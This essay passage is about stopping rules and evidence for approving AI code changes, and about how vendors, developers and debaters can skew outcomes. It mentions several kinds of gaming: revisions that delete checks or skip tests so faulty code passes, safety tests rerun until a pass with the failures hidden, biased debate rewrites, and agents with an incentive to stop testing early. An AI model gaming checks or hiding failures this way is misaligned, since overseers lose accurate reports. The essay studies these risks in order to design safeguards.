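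The study followed a single series of revisions, so it can't show that three is usually the right number. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite other work with similar results. Lee and colleagues (2026) found that most models don't consistently improve their answers over successive turns without targeted feedback. Tan and colleagues (2026) found that revising translations mainly made them more fluent, with limited gains in how well they conveyed the meaning.

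More criticism doesn't necessarily improve code either. Dong's extra sentence more than doubled the number of faulty programs flagged, but the share of programs that passed the hidden tests after one revision rose by only 5.4 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 12.1. The system Dong used allows three revisions by default. It warns the auditor when a revision deletes a check or skips a test, since either could make faulty code appear to pass.

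The engineer can run the same tests on every version and keep the one that does best. But each revision may introduce new flaws, so an estimate of the flaws left in the version the critics reviewed doesn't apply to the revised one. She needs at least one fresh critique of the version she chooses before merging it.

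## Does it matter who decides when to stop?

So far the engineer has decided when to stop collecting judgments. Often somebody else decides, such as the company that sells the coding agent. If that company wants the login change merged, it can influence the decision by choosing when to stop, even if every verdict is honest and the engineer sees them all.

Suppose the vendor asks judges about the change one at a time, publishes each verdict immediately, and stops when it likes. Before any votes, the engineer thinks the change is 30% likely to be safe. Merging an unsafe change is as bad for her as rejecting a safe one, so she merges if the probability that the change is safe reaches 50%. As in the example of Wald's test, each judge is right 70% of the time, independently of the others.

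The odds start at 3 to 7, and each vote to merge multiplies them by 7/3, so a lead of one vote brings her to exactly 50%. The vendor therefore stops as soon as the votes to merge are one ahead. If the change is safe, that happens sooner or later. If it is unsafe, it happens three times in seven, because any sequence of votes that ends one ahead is 7/3 times as probable for a safe change as for an unsafe one. The chance of approval is:

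0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Even if the vendor buys at most nine votes per change, it gets 58% of its changes approved. The table shows what happens to 100 such changes.

| Evidence | Safe changes merged | Unsafe changes merged | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Votes until the vendor stops | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Votes until the answer is nearly certain | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The engineer's probabilities are well calibrated, so when she thinks a change is 50% likely to be safe, half of such changes are. But her decisions are correct no more often than if she had rejected every change unread. A Bayesian can ignore the vendor's stopping plan when she interprets the votes, but the plan determines how useful they are to her.

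### At most p/θ

The economists Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo analyzed this kind of influence in *Influence through ignorance* (2007). Suppose the decision-maker starts at probability p and approves at θ. She can't expect new evidence to raise her probability on average, because then she should have raised it already. Let Q be the chance that the evidence brings her to θ, and L the probability at which the other party gives up. The two outcomes must average out to p:

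Qθ + (1 − Q)L = p, so Q = (p − L)/(θ − L)

Q is largest when L is 0, which means the other party keeps going until the case is hopeless. The chance of approval is then p/θ. More accurate judges would reach a decision in fewer votes but wouldn't change this limit.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same numbers in an example where a prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the full result. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor wants convictions, but still convicts 60% of all defendants.

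The engineer can't treat the vendor's decision to stop as a warning, because the vendor knows nothing that she doesn't. *A Theory of Influence* (2005), an earlier version of Brocas and Carrillo's paper, contrasts this with hiding results. If the engineer knew that the vendor was holding back a result it could prove, she would assume the worst. The paper's example of choosing when to stop is a committee chairman who can ask for another reference letter or call a vote. Members who refused to read the letters would be no better off.

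She would be better off if she could order an audit that showed for certain whether the change is safe. Suppose the audit cost a tenth as much as a mistake. She would then order it unless she was at least 90% sure either way. To win approval without an audit, the vendor has to keep collecting votes until she is 90% sure the change is safe, which lowers its chance of approval to 0.3/0.9, or 33%. She decides correctly about 97 times in 100 and never has to pay for the audit. According to a USC news release on the 2007 paper, competition between sources of information also reduces this kind of influence and can sometimes eliminate it.

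The influence also depends on her decision having a threshold. If she instead paid the vendor in proportion to the probability that the change was safe, the vendor would earn the same on average no matter when it stopped.

### When the applicant pays for the tests

Votes were free in that example. Tests usually cost the applicant money, so an approver who demands too much may get less evidence. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, studied this problem for new drugs, where a company pays for the trials and a regulator or doctor decides. They compared three arrangements:

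- **The applicant decides when to stop.** It makes a single request, which the approver must accept or reject. It stops as soon as the approver is just willing to accept, so the approver gains nothing from the evidence.
- **The approver can always ask for more.** The approver sets a higher standard because somebody else is paying. Facing that standard, the applicant gives up sooner when results are poor.
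- **The approver commits to a standard in advance.** The best standard lies between the other two, and both sides do better than when the approver can keep asking for more.

Suppose each vote costs the vendor $10 and a merged change earns it $100. If the engineer promises to merge at a lead of two votes, which makes the change 70% likely to be safe, the vendor expects a profit of about $9. It therefore starts asking judges, and gives up if the votes against ever take the lead. The engineer then decides correctly 81% of the time instead of 70%. But once the lead reaches two, she would benefit from demanding a lead of three. A vendor that foresaw this would expect to lose about $3 and would never ask the first judge, so the promise is valuable only if she can't break it.

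Henry and Ottaviani find that advance commitment gives the best possible result when tests are free and delay does no harm. When tests or delays are expensive enough, they find that letting the applicant decide gives the applicant and the approver a higher combined payoff, because fewer good products are abandoned and good products are approved sooner. That payoff leaves out anyone else whom an unsafe AI model might harm, so the finding is a weak argument for letting AI developers decide when their own testing is finished.

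### Testing a model until it passes

A developer that tests its own model has the same influence as the vendor and may also be able to hide failed runs. Suppose an unsafe model passes a safety test 10% of the time because its answers are partly random. If the developer runs the test ten times, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass, which it could publish without the failures. Readers who think they are seeing the only run will be misled, unlike the engineer when she saw every vote.

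Henry and Ottaviani note that private testing leads to the same outcome as public testing if the applicant can prove its results and the approver can see how long the research lasted. An approver shown one passing run can't tell whether it passed by luck without knowing how many runs there were. If the approver knows there were ten, it can ask for the other nine.

A fee for each attempt may not discourage such testing. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that ordinary pass/fail tests often give developers a reason to game the tests when their models break the rules. If a model that should fail passes 5% of the time, and approval is worth $100 million, each attempt is worth $5 million on average, so trying is still profitable if the fee is lower than that.

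We also shouldn't count on readers to be skeptical enough. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory experiment in which people playing researchers could select their samples strategically to win approval. They behaved much as theory predicts, but those evaluating their results departed from it significantly.

### Speaking last

In a judged debate, the final speaker can make a claim that nobody has a chance to answer. A debater who knows which round is last therefore has a reason to save a weak but persuasive claim for it.

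Banning new evidence from the final speeches limits what a debater can save for the end, but a debater can still win votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates between AI models about detective stories, with new evidence banned from the final speeches. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttal to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or making the speeches longer. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. On average, the rewriting shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points.

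The order of answers can strongly affect the outcome of a panel discussion. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had ten copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers in a set order, and answer again. Putting the correct answers last raised a small model's accuracy on logic puzzles from 41.2% in the usual order to 64.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 87.2% to 90.4%. Later answers had more influence whether they were right or wrong. In one test, adding 20 opposing answers after 40 that agreed shifted the outcome about halfway.

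Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, found the opposite when models actually speak in turn. They teamed one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one for four rounds. When the two sides started with different answers and the team chose one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The team's accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last.

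These results are compatible. In the 2025 experiment, every model had already answered independently, so coming last only meant being nearest the end of the text. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the first speaker's answer shaped what the others wrote.

The effect of order can also fade. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), AI agents leaned further right early on if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, it mostly made no difference whether an opinionated or a neutral agent had spoken first. An organizer who controlled the order and the stopping point could therefore end the discussion while the first speaker still had an advantage. The engineer can guard against this by collecting each judge's first verdict separately, then shuffling the order in which each judge reads the other verdicts.

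### What the remedies cost

Publishing a rule beforehand prevents the interested party from choosing when to stop. If the engineer requires exactly 19 votes on every change, the vendor has nothing to decide, but the engineer needs about twice as many votes as with Wald's test. A published rule also binds her if she later finds that she set the standard too low.

A hidden or random end stops debaters from saving a claim for the last round. If a debate has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, it lasts five rounds on average, but a fifth of debates end after the first. The engineer could guarantee three rounds before the random ending begins, but a debate that narrows the dispute step by step might still end before the remaining point is small enough to check.

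She could instead let each side reply to any new claim. A reply may contain another new claim, though, so the debate could go on indefinitely. Liu and colleagues' ban on new evidence in the final speeches prevents this, but it would also exclude a real flaw that a debater found late. For login code, she would do better to allow a late claim if she can test it directly.

Under full reporting, the developer records each run before it starts and reports all of them, including abandoned ones, which makes failures harder to hide. Somebody outside the company has to check the records, and readers have to separate bad results from runs that ended because a server crashed. Developers may also do less exploratory testing if every poor result becomes public. Full reporting also can't reveal the results of tests that nobody ran. *Too much information?* (2008), a news release about Brocas and Carrillo's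 work, gives the example of a drug company that must publish every study but can choose not to run follow-up trials once early results look good. A regulator would therefore need to require a minimum set of tests as well.

### Can an AI agent decide when it has enough evidence?

An agent with nothing to gain from approval may still be bad at deciding when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) gave AI agents questions that required combining two facts, a search tool, and a limit of eight actions. In some runs, the researchers made the tool return paragraphs about unrelated subjects. They also asked each agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful.

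The agents labeled 97–100% of the failing tool's results useless, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one on its own. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right, because it could often work out the answer from memory.

The researchers then tried adding to the agents' prompt. In one version, they stated the number of actions left and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. In another, they told the agents to answer after five useless results in a row. They compared these prompts with an external program that counted useless results and forced the agent to answer after five in a row. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over six patterns of tool failure, including one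 with no failure.

| Model | Basic prompt | Limit stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 20.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 26.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 43.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 52.6% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | – | – | 59.8% |

Telling the models the rule helped much less than enforcing it. Telling them the action limit worked about as well as enforcing the rule for most models and better for Qwen2.5-7B, but it mainly made the three smallest models wait until the deadline to answer. When the tool kept failing, 51–79% of their answers came on the last possible action. When the limit was doubled to 16 actions, these models moved their answers to the sixteenth and made about twice as many searches, with no gain in accuracy. Under the enforced rule, doubling the limit did not change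 the stopping point.

Zhang and colleagues compared agents' decisions at the same step to check whether they were responding to the evidence or just to how long they had been searching. An agent that responds to a run of useless results should answer more often when every result so far has been useless than when an earlier one was useful. With the basic prompt, all four open models answered more often when an earlier result had been useful. Adding a price for each search or showing the agents a running count of useless results didn't make the smaller models base their stopping decisions on the evidence.

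Stronger models may need less help deciding when to stop. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without any prompting. Enforcing the rule raised its score by about two points on 100 questions, which could be due to chance. Even so, the model used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

The limit of five useless results suited this experiment because tools that recovered did so after at most three failures. If a tool stays down longer, the same limit could make an agent give up just before the tool recovers, so the engineer would have to set the limit from her own records.

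She should also keep the count outside the agent, because a coding agent rewarded for merged changes has the same incentive as the vendor to stop testing at a convenient moment. The program that enforces the rule may not need the agent's opinion. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, simply checking how many words a result shared with the question worked about as well as the agents' judgments.
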